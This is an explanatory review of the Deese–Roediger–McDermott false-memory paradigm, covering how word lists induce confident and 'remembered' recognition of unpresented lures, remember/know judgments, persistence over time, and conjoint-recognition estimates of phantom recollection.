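# Confident and "remembered" false memories in Deese–Roediger–McDermott word-list studies

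## What is a Deese–Roediger–McDermott experiment, and what do its judgments measure?

Researchers use the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) task to produce false memories in the laboratory. People hear or read a list of words that are all associated with one word the experimenter leaves out. For example, the list might include bed, rest, awake and tired, but not "sleep". Researchers call the missing word the critical lure and the listed words the studied words. When people try to write down the list a moment later, many include the critical lure. When they see it on a test, many accept it as a word from the list.

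James Deese published the first such lists in 1959, and Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, turned them into the procedure now named after all three. In their review, *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, Coane, McBride and colleagues (2021) describe the effect as highly replicable and report more than 2,450 citations of the 1995 paper by January 2021. Researchers have written lists in Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Romanian, and have run the task in Chinese and Japanese. As few as four or five related words can produce the effect, and a warning before the list reduces it but does not eliminate it.

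### A session with the "sleep" list

The second of Roediger and McDermott's two experiments shows the full procedure. Thirty undergraduates at Rice University each heard a recording of a man reading 16 lists of 15 words, at about one word every second and a half. The "sleep" list, which left out the word "sleep" itself, was bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, night, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, pillow, peace, yawn and drowsy. The words most strongly associated with the missing word generally came first.

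After each list, the students heard either a tone or a knock. One sound meant that they should spend two minutes writing down the words they had just heard, in any order and without hints, a task called free recall. The other meant that they should spend two minutes on multiplication and division. Because the sound came only after the last word, the students could not listen harder to the lists they would have to recall.

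About five minutes after the last list, the students received a recognition test, a sheet with 96 words in random order, and circled "old" or "new" beside each one. Half were studied words, three from each list the student had heard. Another 16 were the critical lures for those lists, such as "sleep" for the list that included bed, rest and awake. The remaining 32 came from eight lists the student had not heard: 24 ordinary list words and the eight critical lures. The unheard lists supplied a baseline, since people might be inclined to call a word like "sleep" old whatever they had listened to. Roediger and McDermott rotated the lists across groups of students, so that each list was unheard for some of them.

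In the first, plainer experiment, Roediger read six lists of 12 words aloud to 36 students in a class on human memory, who recalled each list straight away. He told them not to guess and to write down only words they were reasonably confident they had heard. Their recognition sheet had 42 words: 12 studied words, the six critical lures, 12 words with no particular relation to any list, and 12 with a weak relation to one (couch and floor, for the list built around "chair"). The students rated how sure they were that each word was old or new, instead of circling one or the other.

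### Where the lists came from

Deese wanted only to predict intrusions, the wrong words people write down in free recall. Each of his 36 lists contained the 12 words people most often give when they hear a particular word and say the first thing that comes to mind. The list for "needle" included thread, pin, eye, sewing, thimble and haystack. He tested 50 people, according to slides on the Personality Project, a psychology teaching site.

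Some of the lists reliably led people to recall the missing word, and others did not. To find out why, Deese measured association in the opposite direction, from the list words to the missing word. He recorded how often people answered "needle" to sewing, to point, to thimble and so on, and averaged those probabilities over the whole list. Across lists, this average correlated at .87 with the probability that a different group of people would falsely recall the missing word, so it statistically accounts for roughly three quarters of the variation between lists (.87² ≈ .76). The "butterfly" list also contained 12 associates of its missing word, but those words did not make people think of "butterfly", and Deese observed no false recalls from that list.

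Hardly anyone followed up Deese's result. Roediger and McDermott counted only 14 citations of his paper since the main citation index began in 1969. The result also conflicted with the common assumption that people recall word lists accurately, more or less by rote. In 1932 Frederic Bartlett reported that people distorted a folktale when they recalled it repeatedly, and later researchers mostly looked for false memories in similarly meaningful material, such as prose, slide sequences and videotapes. Benton Underwood did find in 1965 that people falsely recognised words associated with earlier ones in a list, but the effect was often small in later work. In a 1979 experiment by L. M. Paul, people called 20% of unheard synonyms old, compared with 17% of words unrelated to the list.

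### How often people recall the missing word

False recall means producing the critical lure when trying to recall the list. It happened on 40% of the lists in the first experiment and on 55% in the second. The second experiment used longer lists (15 words instead of 12), but it also used more lists and a tape rather than a live reader, so Roediger and McDermott could not attribute the increase to length alone.

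In the second experiment, the students recalled 47% of the studied words from the middle of the list (positions 4 to 11). They produced the critical lure, a word they had never heard, slightly more often, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = .08). People recall the first and last words of a list best and the middle words worst. Over all positions, the students recalled 62% of the studied words.

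In the first experiment, all wrong words other than the critical lure together appeared on only 14% of the lists, whereas loose guessing would have produced wrong words of every kind. Students also tended to recall the lure late, with 2% of these false recalls in the first fifth of what a student wrote and 63% in the last fifth. Roediger and McDermott suggest that recalling the other words may itself help to bring the lure to mind.

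Some features of the design push these rates up. The six lists in the first experiment were, with one exception, those that had produced the most false recall for Deese, so the 40% rate applies to strong lists and is a poor guide to the rate for an arbitrary set of associated words. In the second experiment, one student said afterwards that the lists seemed designed to make her think of a missing word. She was the only participant with no false recalls, and Roediger and McDermott replaced her data with a new student's. Keeping her among the 30 participants would have lowered the 55% rate by about three points at most.

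In what Coane and colleagues call the activation-monitoring framework, words form a network in memory, and hearing one word partly activates its neighbours. Bed, pillow and snore each pass some activation to "sleep", so after 15 such words it comes to mind easily even though nobody has said it. The person then has to work out whether the word came from the tape or from their own thoughts, and a false memory follows when that check fails. In fuzzy-trace theory, people store both a verbatim trace of the words and a gist trace of what the list was about. "Sleep" fits the gist perfectly, and the verbatim trace usually fades sooner. Once it is gone, the person has little basis for rejecting the word. Both accounts include one process that makes the error likely and another that can prevent it.

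### Hits, false alarms and confidence ratings

On the recognition test, a hit is an "old" answer to a studied word, and a false alarm is an "old" answer to a word the person did not study. A false alarm to a critical lure is an instance of false recognition. Researchers report hits and false alarms as rates, so a student who circles "old" for 36 of the 48 studied words has a hit rate of .75. The hit rate has to be compared with the false-alarm rates, because someone who circled "old" for every word would have a hit rate of 1. If the student also accepts 12 of the 16 critical lures, the false-alarm rate for lures is .75 as well, and the student's answers do not distinguish studied words from lures. If the same student accepts only two or three of the 32 words from unheard lists, general carelessness cannot explain the high rate for lures.

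In the first experiment, students rated each word 4 if they were sure it was old, 3 if it was probably old, 2 if it was probably new and 1 if they were sure it was new. The scale had no midpoint, so they had to choose between old and new. Roediger and McDermott counted a 3 or a 4 as an "old" answer, and a 4 as a high-confidence one. The students gave critical lures a 4 more than half the time. Researchers can use these ratings to measure resolution, which is whether people are surer of studied words than of critical lures. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct, is harder to measure because "sure" and "probably" do not correspond to specific percentages.

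### Remember and know judgments

Confidence ratings don't measure what a memory is like for the person who has it. Tulving proposed in 1985 that people sort the items they recognise into those they remember and those they merely know occurred, and Roediger and McDermott adopted this method in their second experiment. When students circled "old" for a word, they also wrote R or K beside it before moving on to the next.

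The instructions told students to mark a word R if they vividly remembered its presentation, such as something distinctive in the speaker's voice, the word before or after it, or what they were thinking when they heard it. They were to mark it K if they were sure it had been on the tape but had no feeling of remembering the moment they heard it. Only memories of the tape counted, so students were not to mark "sleep" R because they remembered writing it on the recall sheet.

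A remember judgment is therefore a person's report about an experience, and researchers can seldom check such reports. The DRM task lets them check one aspect. Nobody said "sleep" on the tape, so participants had no experience of hearing it there to recall, and psychologists call an R beside it illusory recollection.

In *Remembering and knowing* (1993), Rajaram tested whether R and K are only other names for "very sure" and "fairly sure". Rajaram briefly flashed a masked copy of some words just before they appeared on the test, which should make them easier to perceive. People then called more of those words old, and the increase was in know judgments, while remember judgments did not change. Confidence ratings collected with the same design did not simply reproduce this pattern, and Rajaram concluded that people do not make the judgments on confidence alone. Gardiner, Gawlik and Richardson-Klavehn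 (1994) also concluded from this and similar evidence that the two states are not equivalent to levels of confidence.

The meaning of a K is less clear. *Reporting Recollective Experiences*, a critique in the journal *Psychological Science*, objects that the usual instructions conflate factual knowledge with a feeling of familiarity. The same problem can arise with word lists, where one student may write K because "sleep" feels familiar and another because a list with pillow, snore and drowsy on it must have included "sleep". The instructions reserved K for words the student was sure of, but gave no third option to a student who circled "old" on a hunch. R is defined more tightly, so a false R is harder to explain as a misuse of the categories.

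The students wrote R, for "remember", beside many of the critical lures, although Roediger and McDermott had expected few such judgments. In nearly all earlier experiments that used remember/know judgments, people had labelled their false alarms mainly as known. Psychologists usually took know judgments to arise from fluency, the ease with which a person processes a word or brings it to mind, when the source of that ease is not apparent. If the list words activate "sleep" in an associative network, the word should feel familiar on the test but carry no trace of a speaker's voice. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye had also noted in 1981 that memories of real events typically contain more detail of place and time than memories of imagined ones, so a word that the student had at most thought of should have had little such detail.

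## How sure are people that they heard a word that was not on the list?

In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, 36 students rated words on a four-point confidence scale, where a 3 or 4 counted as "old". They called 86% of the studied words and 84% of the critical lures old, a difference that could easily be chance. They called only 21% of the weakly related words and 2% of the unrelated ones old, so they were not calling words old indiscriminately.

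The result was different for the top rating, which meant that a student was sure the word was old. Students gave it to 75% of the studied words and 58% of the lures, a reliable difference (p < .001). For the average student, that was nine of the 12 studied words on the sheet and about three and a half of the six lures. The mean ratings were 3.6 for studied words and 3.3 for lures.

Students gave fewer 4s to lures than to studied words, and 3s made up most of the difference. They rated 26% of the lures "probably old", against 11% of the studied words. They were sure that 8% of the lures were new, close to the 5% for studied words and far from the 80% for unrelated words. Among the words they called old, they were sure of 87% of the studied words and 69% of the lures. They were therefore less confident about a lure such as "sleep" than about a studied word such as "bed", but they seldom doubted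 the lure enough to reject it.

At the end of the session the experimenter read the six lures aloud and asked who had recognised them on the test. Most students raised their hands for several.

### A wider gap among young adults

The gap was wider when Norman and Schacter (1997) used the same four-point scale in *False recognition in younger and older adults*. In their second experiment, they tested 24 Harvard undergraduates, averaging about 19 years old, and 24 older adults aged 61 to 72. Everyone heard 16 lists and took a 96-word test, as in Roediger and McDermott's second experiment, but the test words appeared one at a time on a computer. Whenever people pressed 3 or 4, they also answered six questions about what they remembered of the word.

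| Share of words | Rice students, Roediger and McDermott | Young adults, Norman and Schacter | Older adults, Norman and Schacter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied words called "old" | 86% | 74% | 67% |
| Lures called "old" | 84% | 52% | 67% |
| Studied words rated "sure old" | 75% | 60% | 53% |
| Lures rated "sure old" | 58% | 30% | 49% |
| Studied words rated "sure new" | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Lures rated "sure new" | 8% | 21% | 16% |

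The Harvard students rated studied words "sure old" twice as often as lures, and they rejected about half the lures. Among the older adults, the difference in "sure old" ratings was four points, no larger than the standard error of either figure, so the experiment gives no good evidence that they were surer of the words they had heard than of the lures.

The older adults were slightly more willing to say "old" to any word. They accepted 12% of the lures for lists they had not heard, compared with 8% for the students. Norman and Schacter subtracted these baselines to correct for this, and the pattern remained. The students' corrected scores were 70% for studied words and 44% for lures, and the older adults' were 59% and 55%. Only the difference in studied words was statistically reliable on its own, but the gap between studied words and lures was reliably smaller for the older adults.

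### What may move the gap

Students in one experiment were sure they had heard 58% of the lures, compared with 30% in the other. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to a single cause, though some possible causes have better evidence than others.

The choice of lists is probably the strongest explanation for the difference between the two studies' results. The six lists in Roediger and McDermott's first experiment were nearly all among Deese's strongest, whereas Norman and Schacter drew on the full set of 24. *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm* (Coburn, Dogra and colleagues, 2021) cites two sets of norms, in which false recognition ranged from 27% to 84% across 36 lists and from 11% to 84% across 55. The average rate for Roediger and McDermott's six lists was as high as the rate for the strongest list in either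 set.

Beato and Arndt (2021), in *Questioning the Role of Forward Associative Strength in False Memories*, tested whether association from the missing word to the list words matters for recognition. They varied its strength while holding constant association in the other direction, which Deese had measured, and false recognition did not change. Across their lists, association from the list words to the missing word correlated strongly with false recognition. These results concern "old" answers. It is a reasonable guess that lists with stronger associations to the missing word also produce more "sure old" answers, which would fit the numbers above.

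The Rice students also had fewer words to remember, 72 against 240 for Norman and Schacter's participants, which may be one reason they were surer of the words they had really heard.

The studies also differ in how much people recalled before the test. The Rice students in the first experiment recalled every list before they rated any words, whereas Norman and Schacter's participants recalled only half of theirs. In Roediger and McDermott's second experiment, students recalled some lists and did arithmetic after others. Recall raised the acceptance of lures from 72% to 81%. Students later accepted 93% of the lures they had written down and 65% of those they had not, though a lure that springs to mind easily might be more likely to be both written down and accepted. But recall raised the acceptance of studied words even more, from 65% to 79%. Recall can therefore explain why people accept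 more words of both kinds, but it does not explain well why lures would catch up with studied words. This evidence covers only "old" answers, because Roediger and McDermott took no confidence ratings in that experiment. Norman and Schacter left recall out of their analyses because it had no bearing on the effects they were testing.

The order of the test may also have contributed to the illusion. In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, the words came in blocks of seven, one block per list, and the lure was always last in its block. When students reached "sleep", they had just judged two studied words from that list and two weakly related ones. Roediger and McDermott thought these words might have primed the lure, making it easier to process and so more familiar. Coane and colleagues point to some independent evidence that related words on the test can cause false recognition. But the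 test in the second experiment was in random order, and students still accepted 72% to 81% of the lures, so priming by the test may add to the illusion but isn't necessary for it.

How lures compare with studied words also depends on which studied words are used. On the first test, these came from the first six positions of each list, which generally held the strongest associates and which people remember best, so the comparison was a demanding one for the lures. For recall, researchers usually compare lures with words from the middle of the list because psychologists assume that people retrieve those words from long-term memory (Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith, 2011).

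Norman and Schacter's procedure may also have discouraged "old" answers, because participants knew that they would have to answer six more questions after a rating of 3 or 4 and none after a 2. In their first experiment, undergraduates who faced no such questions accepted 65% of the lures, against 52% in the second. But this comparison is between experiments, and close questioning does not seem to lower the rate by itself, since undergraduates in the first experiment who had to write an explanation for each answer accepted 77%.

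### When lures match studied words

*Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* says that people recognise lures as often as studied words in "some conditions". Writers on the DRM task often leave out this restriction, but it is needed. The Rice students in both of Roediger and McDermott's experiments, who heard the lists once and took the test within minutes of the last one, answered "old" to lures as often as to studied words. So did Norman and Schacter's older adults, but the young adults in their second experiment accepted 74% of studied words and 52% of lures.

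In Norman and Schacter's first experiment, older adults accepted lures at a higher rate than studied words, while young adults accepted them at a lower rate. These differences cancelled out in the overall averages, which were 78% for lures and 77% for studied words.

The claim that people are as sure of lures as of words they heard is weaker still for "sure old" answers. Both groups of students gave this answer more often to words they had heard than to lures, by 17 percentage points at Rice and 30 at Harvard. Only the older adults gave it about equally often to both. But every group was certain of many words nobody had said, and almost never certain of unrelated words. The Harvard students gave a 4 ("sure old") to 30% of the lures for lists they had heard and to 2% of the lures for lists they had not.

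### Replication

The basic illusion is easy to reproduce. For *Participant Nonnaiveté and the reproducibility of cognitive psychology*, Rolf Zwaan and his colleagues re-ran experiments on nine well-known effects online, including three memory effects. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, they tested hundreds of people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person took the same test twice, with either the same materials or new ones. All nine effects appeared, and they were no smaller in people who had done the task before. Coane and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the DRM illusion replicates both across people and within the same person.

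That fits an informal observation by Roediger and McDermott, who tried the lists on "wily graduate students." The students knew what the lists were for and still showed the effect strongly.

Few publications on false memory are formal replications, however. *Open science practices in the false memory literature* (2024) found 15 replications among 388 publications from 2015 to 2023. Studies that reproduce the illusion can also differ on how sure people are. Norman and Schacter reproduced false recognition with the same kind of lists, but found about half as many "sure old" answers to lures among their students as Roediger and McDermott had.

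### Days and weeks later

False memories can form within seconds and fade more slowly than memories of the studied words. In some experiments that Coburn and colleagues review, people read four related words and, three or four seconds later, falsely recognised a related word that was not on the list (the lure). In *The persistence of false memories in list recall* (1996), McDermott had people recall some lists immediately and others after 30 seconds of arithmetic. On the immediate test, people recalled more studied words than lures. After the delay, they recalled the two equally often, because recall of studied words had dropped and recall of lures had not.

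McDermott also tested whether more study would eliminate the illusion. After five rounds of studying and recalling the lists, people still produced the lure, but less often. When she tested them again a day later, false recall had risen and accurate recall had fallen. In her other experiment, both fell over a two-day delay, but after the delay people recalled lures more often than studied words. The comparison across those two days is rough because people first recalled one list at a time and later recalled all 24 together.

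Coburn and colleagues searched for every article in which researchers had tested memory for the same DRM lists at two or more times, and found 40. In the recall experiments, studied words nearly always faded faster than lures, and lures often held steady for up to three weeks. Recognition results were less consistent. In one experiment people accepted fewer studied words after 24 hours but just as many lures, while in another, acceptance of both declined at a similar rate over 48 hours. Coburn and colleagues suspect that much of the disagreement comes from differences in the number of lists, the length of the lists and whether people recalled them before the recognition test. They still conclude that false memories of lures last longer overall than memories of studied words.

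Two experiments, one testing recall in 60 students and the other testing recognition in 120, used the same lists to measure the effect at delays of up to two months. Students heard eight lists of 15 words, and a different group took the test at each delay so earlier tests could not influence later ones. In the recall experiment, students had to recall all eight lists together, which is why the figures for immediate recall are much lower than Roediger and McDermott's.

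| Delay | Studied words recalled | Lures recalled | Studied words called "old" | Lures called "old" | Lures for unheard lists called "old" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 28% | 67% | 76% | 18% |
| 2 days | not tested | not tested | 59% | 68% | 27% |
| 2 weeks | 7% | 27% | 52% | 64% | 23% |
| 2 months | 4% | 12% | 40% | 44% | 34% |

In recall, the students lost more than half of the studied words in two weeks but almost none of the lures. The lures faded only between two weeks and two months. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts this pattern if people lose the exact words before the theme. Coburn and colleagues think an account based on activation can accommodate it too, because a dozen or more list words have each strengthened the lure.

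On the recognition test, the rates at which students called studied words and lures old fell similarly over time, with the rate for lures slightly higher throughout. After two months, students called 44% of the lures old, but also 34% of the lures for lists they had not heard. Most of the apparent lasting false memory at that point is a general tendency to call words old when students could no longer place them.

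Researchers have paid less attention to confidence over time than to accuracy. Coburn and colleagues describe an experiment in which people heard five lists and recalled them immediately, one week later or three weeks later. Their confidence in the studied words they recalled fell with the delay, but their confidence in the lures they recalled did not. People are more confident in studied words than in lures a few minutes after the lists, and this gap may therefore shrink over the following weeks. However, the ratings cover only the words people recalled, and after three weeks people recall few of the words they studied.

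## Do people say they remember the missing word or only that it seems familiar?

In Roediger and McDermott's second experiment, students who falsely recognised a missing word usually said they remembered hearing it. They had recalled half of the lists straight away, and on the later test they wrote R, for "remember", or K, for "know", beside each word they recognised.

For lists they had recalled, the students called 81% of the lures old and wrote R (for "remember") beside 72% of those. They wrote R beside the same percentage of the studied words they called old from those lists.

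| Words on the test | Called "old" | Marked R | R as a share of "old" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied words, list recalled first | 79% | 57% | 72% |
| Lures, list recalled first | 81% | 58% | 72% |
| Studied words, list not recalled | 65% | 41% | 63% |
| Lures, list not recalled | 72% | 38% | 53% |

Lures and studied words differed more on lists the students had not recalled. Students marked R for 63% of the studied words they accepted, but for only 53% of the lures they accepted. Because they accepted a larger share of the lures than of the studied words, the overall proportions marked R were still close, at 38% for lures and 41% for studied words.

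Recalling a list before the test increased remember judgments, not know judgments. Remember judgments made up almost all of the increase in "old" answers for studied words. For lures, they rose by 20 points while know judgments fell by 11. The students could not choose which lists to recall, so recall itself caused the difference. Possibly, a student who had written "sleep" on the recall sheet later mistook the memory of writing it for a memory of hearing it on the tape, even though the instructions told students to judge only the tape.

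The students wrote R beside 73% of the lures they had falsely recalled and K beside 20%. Among the words they had not recalled but accepted anyway, they gave an R to 58% of the lures and 52% of the studied words. These comparisons are correlational, so they do not show that writing a lure down made students remember it.

The students called "old" 11% of the ordinary words from unheard lists and 16% of the lures for those lists, but they marked most of these false alarms K rather than R. Norman and Schacter found an even sharper contrast in their first experiment, where undergraduates marked as remembered 39% of the lures for lists they had heard and none of the lures for lists they had not heard.

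### Does "remember" only mean "very sure"?

Norman and Schacter raised the possibility that the students had no memory of any particular moment, but found "sleep" so familiar that they chose the strongest answer available. They cited a 1996 discussion of the issue by Donaldson.

A signal detection model assumes that every word on the test produces some amount of memory strength and that a person has two cut-offs on that scale. They call a word old if it passes the lower cut-off, marking it R (remember) if it also passes the higher one and K (know) if it does not. On this view, remember and know judgments are confidence ratings. A lure strengthened by 15 related words could easily pass the higher cut-off without the person recollecting anything.

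To separate certainty from remembering, the instructions told students to write K if they were certain of a word but had no feeling of remembering it. Students may not always have followed that distinction.

A better reply comes from experiments in which confidence and remember judgments do not match. For example, Rajaram's masked flashes raised know judgments but not remember judgments. If the two judgments were cut-offs on a single scale of strength, extra strength should normally push some words past the higher cut-off too. Norman and Schacter cite the same work for the finding that people sometimes make remember judgments with low confidence and know judgments with high confidence.

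Rajaram's experiment shows that the two kinds of judgment can differ, but it did not use DRM lists, so it does not show that they differ for a word like "sleep". Norman and Schacter therefore thought that remember judgments about lures might still rest on confident feelings of familiarity.

The DRM results are only a weak test of whether "remember" means "sure". In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, the share of accepted words that students were "sure" of was 18 percentage points higher for studied words than for lures. In the second, after recall, the share of accepted words that students said they remembered was the same for both. If "remember" meant "sure", the gaps should be similar. But the experiments used different students, different numbers of lists and studied words from different list positions, which might explain the difference.

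### Asking people to write down what they remember

Norman and Schacter designed their first experiment to test the familiarity explanation. They gave 24 Harvard undergraduates and 24 older adults, aged 62 to 79, the same lists and kind of test as in Roediger and McDermott's second experiment, including remember and know judgments. Half of the participants also wrote a short note beside every word, giving the reason for their answer and how confident they were. For a remember judgment, they had to write exactly what they remembered about hearing the word.

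Asking for a written explanation was meant to make people notice when they had only a strong feeling of familiarity, so that they would change their answer to "know" or "new". People who recollected something specific were expected to have something to write and to keep their "remember" answer.

| Share of words | Students, no explanation | Students, explanation | Older adults, no explanation | Older adults, explanation |
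|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lures called "old" | 65% | 77% | 80% | 90% |
| Lures judged remembered | 39% | 32% | 58% | 59% |
| Lures judged known | 26% | 45% | 22% | 31% |
| Studied words called "old" | 79% | 79% | 73% | 76% |
| Studied words judged remembered | 53% | 54% | 51% | 55% |
| Studied words judged known | 26% | 25% | 22% | 21% |

Explaining their answers did not significantly reduce the students' remember judgments about lures, which went from 39% to 32%, and did not reduce the older adults' at all. Norman and Schacter took this as evidence against the idea that strong but unspecific familiarity causes false recognition of lures.

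The result for the students is uncertain because only about a dozen were in each condition, and the standard errors of the two percentages were 6 and 5 points. The data are therefore compatible with a true fall of about 20 points or with a small rise. Requiring an explanation did not eliminate false remembering, but it may have reduced it.

The students' know judgments about lures rose from 26% to 45%. The drop in remember judgments could account for at most seven of those 19 points, so most of the extra know judgments must have gone to lures that students would otherwise have called new. The change was specific to the students' answers to lures, and Norman and Schacter found a reliable three-way interaction between age, type of word and explanation. This kind of careful reflection did not make the students better at rejecting words they had not heard.

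Under the two-cut-off account, studied words and lures that pass the lower cut-off equally often should also pass the higher one equally often, if their strengths are equally spread out. The students who explained their answers called nearly equal shares of studied words and lures old (79% and 77%), but said they remembered 54% of the studied words and only 32% of the lures. The account could still fit these figures if the strengths of the lures are less spread out, so that many fall just short of the higher cut-off. But that is an additional assumption, and the students who gave no explanations did not show the same pattern.

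Older adults judged more lures remembered than the students did, and slightly fewer studied words when nobody had to explain their judgments. The age difference depended reliably on the type of word. *Aging reduces veridical remembering but increases false remembering*, by McCabe, Roediger and colleagues, reviewed the studies of ageing that used these judgments and concluded that older adults remember fewer studied words and falsely remember more words that were never presented.

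People's written explanations also affect how to interpret a "remember" (R) response. For both studied words and lures, most explanations mentioned related words or thoughts rather than the moment of hearing the word.

### How the instructions affect the answers

The definition of "remember" allows such explanations, because in both experiments students could write R if they remembered the word before or after the one on the test. Remembering a neighbour is good evidence of remembering the word itself when the list's words are unrelated, but much weaker evidence with a DRM list. A student who sees "sleep" and remembers hearing "snore" and "pillow" may believe that these were its neighbours. The student is following the instructions and using real memories of other words, but the R is still wrong. This could make false remembering more common in DRM studies than it would be under a stricter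 definition.

Researchers also define "know" in different ways. Some instructions describe it as a feeling of familiarity, others emphasise confidence, and others combine the two. Some researchers replace the labels with "familiar" or with neutral names such as "Type A", because "I know" normally suggests certainty. When researchers asked people outside psychology what they mean by "I remember" and "I know", their answers did not match memory researchers' definitions of recollection and familiarity.

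*Varieties of Recollective Experience* (Kihlstrom, 2019) used four variants of the task to argue for three categories instead of two: remembering a past episode, knowing that a word was there much as one knows a fact, and feeling that it is familiar. In a DRM test, the last two would separate students who infer that "sleep" must have been on the list from those who only find it familiar.

Adding a "guess" option can separate guesses from "remember" and "know" judgments. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* (Abadie and Rousselle, 2023) describes two experiments in which people studied four related words and answered "remember", "know" or "guess" a few seconds later. People falsely recognised about 17% of the related words they had not studied, and split these responses roughly evenly among the three categories. The proportion of remember judgments is well below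 that for Roediger and McDermott's lures, but the lists were also much shorter, so the guess option alone cannot explain the difference.

### Estimating recollection without asking about it

All of these results depend on people describing their own experience correctly. Conjoint recognition instead estimates illusory recollection from "yes" and "no" answers alone. The method comes from fuzzy-trace theory, whose core assumption is that people can retrieve verbatim and gist traces independently (Stahl and Klauer, 2008). Researchers who use it call illusory recollection of an unpresented word "phantom recollection."

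Liu and Brainerd (2026), in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, set out the procedure. Everybody studies the same kind of list and sees the same kinds of test word: studied words, unstudied words that fit the list, and unrelated words. Different groups then receive different rules for saying "yes":

- accept only words that were on the list;
- accept only words that were not on the list but are related to it;
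- accept both kinds.

The rules matter because different memory states lead to different answers. The table shows how a person who heard bed, rest and awake should respond on seeing "sleep".

| What happens when "sleep" appears | Accept only studied words | Accept only related unstudied words | Accept both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person recollects the real words and realises "sleep" was not among them | No | Yes | Yes |
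| The person has a phantom recollection of hearing "sleep" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Sleep" only seems familiar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing comes to mind | Guess | Guess | Guess |

The second and third rows matter most. Under ordinary instructions, phantom recollection and familiarity both lead people to say "yes", so their answers can't be used to tell the two apart. When people are told to accept only related words that were not studied, someone who seems to remember hearing "sleep" says "no", while someone who finds it merely familiar can't rule out that it was unstudied and says "yes".

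The model turns this into equations. Let *r* be the chance that the person recollects the real words and so rejects "sleep" as unstudied. If that fails, let *p* be the chance of a phantom recollection. If both fail, let *s* be the chance that the word seems familiar, and if nothing comes to mind, let *g* be the chance of guessing "yes". The proportions of lures that people accept are then:

- only studied words: (1 − *r*)*p* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*s* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*g*
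- only related unstudied words: *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*s* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*g*
- both kinds: *r* + (1 − *r*)*p* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*s* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*g*

If people guess equally often under every rule, the rate for "both kinds" minus the rate for "only studied words" equals *r*, and the rate for "both kinds" minus the rate for "only related unstudied words" equals (1 − *r*)*p*.

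In an invented example, people accept 66% of lures when told to accept only studied words, 31% when told to accept only related unstudied words, and 76% when told to accept both. Then *r* is .76 − .66 = .10. The other difference is .76 − .31 = .45, which divided by .90 gives a phantom recollection rate, *p*, of .50. If people accept 10% of unrelated words (*g*), then *s*, estimated from the remaining "yes" answers, is about .40. Phantom recollection would account for 45 of the 66 percentage points of false recognition under ordinary instructions, or about two-thirds.

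People may guess more under one rule than another, so researchers use the unrelated words to estimate a separate guessing rate for each rule. With three more quantities for studied words, the full model has nine unknowns to estimate from nine observed acceptance rates. Liu and Brainerd explain that researchers usually assume two of the guessing rates are equal, which leaves one degree of freedom for checking whether the model fits.

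Brainerd et al. (2001), in *Conjoint recognition and phantom recollection*, applied the method to DRM lists in two experiments and to more conventional material in another. Phantom recollection contributed more than familiarity to false recognition of critical lures and, to their surprise, of other related words that had not been on the lists. Abadie and Rousselle report that in an earlier DRM experiment with this method, phantom recollection accounted for 75% of false recognition of lures and vague memory for the gist for 24%. Phantom recollection was still the larger source a week later.

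These estimates do not depend on how people interpret the word "remember", so they avoid many of the concerns about instructions. But they do not show whether false remembering is more than high confidence. Someone who was extremely sure that "sleep" had been on the list, but recollected nothing about hearing it, would also accept it as a studied word and reject it as a related unstudied one, and the model would count those answers as phantom recollection.

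Fuzzy-trace theory does not sharply separate remembering from familiarity either, since it attributes phantom recollection to especially strong gist traces. According to the theory, strong memory for meaning can produce an experience like recollection, whereas the two cut-off account does not require any such experience. The pattern of "yes" and "no" answers is the same in both cases.

Some evidence suggests that phantom recollection is not simply stronger familiarity. Liu and Brainerd describe an analysis of which of the model's quantities rise and fall together across 478 data sets from the original method. The familiarity estimates for studied and unstudied words formed one group. Phantom recollection fell into a separate group with an error in which a studied test word calls up a different studied word and the person wrongly concludes that the test word was not on the list. But these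 are estimates within one model, and the analysis does not show what people experienced.

### More recent estimates

Conjoint recognition needs a separate group of people for each rule, so Stahl and Klauer introduced a simpler version in which one group classifies each test word as studied, related or unrelated. Liu and Brainerd re-analysed 176 conditions from 26 articles that used the simpler version and concluded that it reliably separates verbatim from gist memory. They also found that people tested this way have particular difficulty rejecting a related word by recollecting the studied ones, and that estimates of this process were often close to zero.

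Abadie and Rousselle used a simplified version to look for phantom recollection within seconds of a list. They gave 39 children aged 8 to 10 and 35 young adults lists of eight words, each on a theme such as "forest", and tested them after a short task with digits. Participants were told the themes in advance. The unstudied related words came from the lists' categories, such as insects or trees, and were not the themes. Adults accepted 47% of these words and children 42%.

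The estimated chance that a related word produced a phantom recollection was .46 for adults (95% interval .35 to .56) and .16 for children, which did not differ reliably from zero. Adults accepted only 47% of related words, so in the model phantom recollection explains nearly all of their false recognition. It explains a little over a third of the children's. Abadie and Rousselle describe the adult figure as half of the false memories, but in their equations it is a proportion of all related words, including those that adults rejected. Both estimates depend on the assumption that nobody rejected a related word by recollecting the real ones. This fits Liu and Brainerd's findings but may not be exactly true.

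Illusory, or phantom, recollection also occurs in recall tests, where people aren't shown the missing word. In *The role of phantom recollection in false recall*, Marche and Brainerd (2012) found high levels of it for DRM lists, using both repeated recall and a version of the conjoint method. They concluded that phantom and true recollection appear to involve different retrieval processes.

Other researchers still use remember and know judgments but correct them. Alvarez-Martinez, Sampedro-Vizcaya and Fernandez-Rey (2024), in *Examining the effects of pleasantness ratings on correct and false recognition*, used a standard correction that treats recollection and familiarity as independent. Raw know judgments understate familiarity because people mark a word "remember" when it is both recollected and familiar. To estimate familiarity, the correction divides the proportion of know judgments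 by the proportion of words not marked "remember". To estimate recollection, it takes the rate of remember judgments, subtracts the rate for words from unheard lists, and divides the result by one minus that unheard-list rate.

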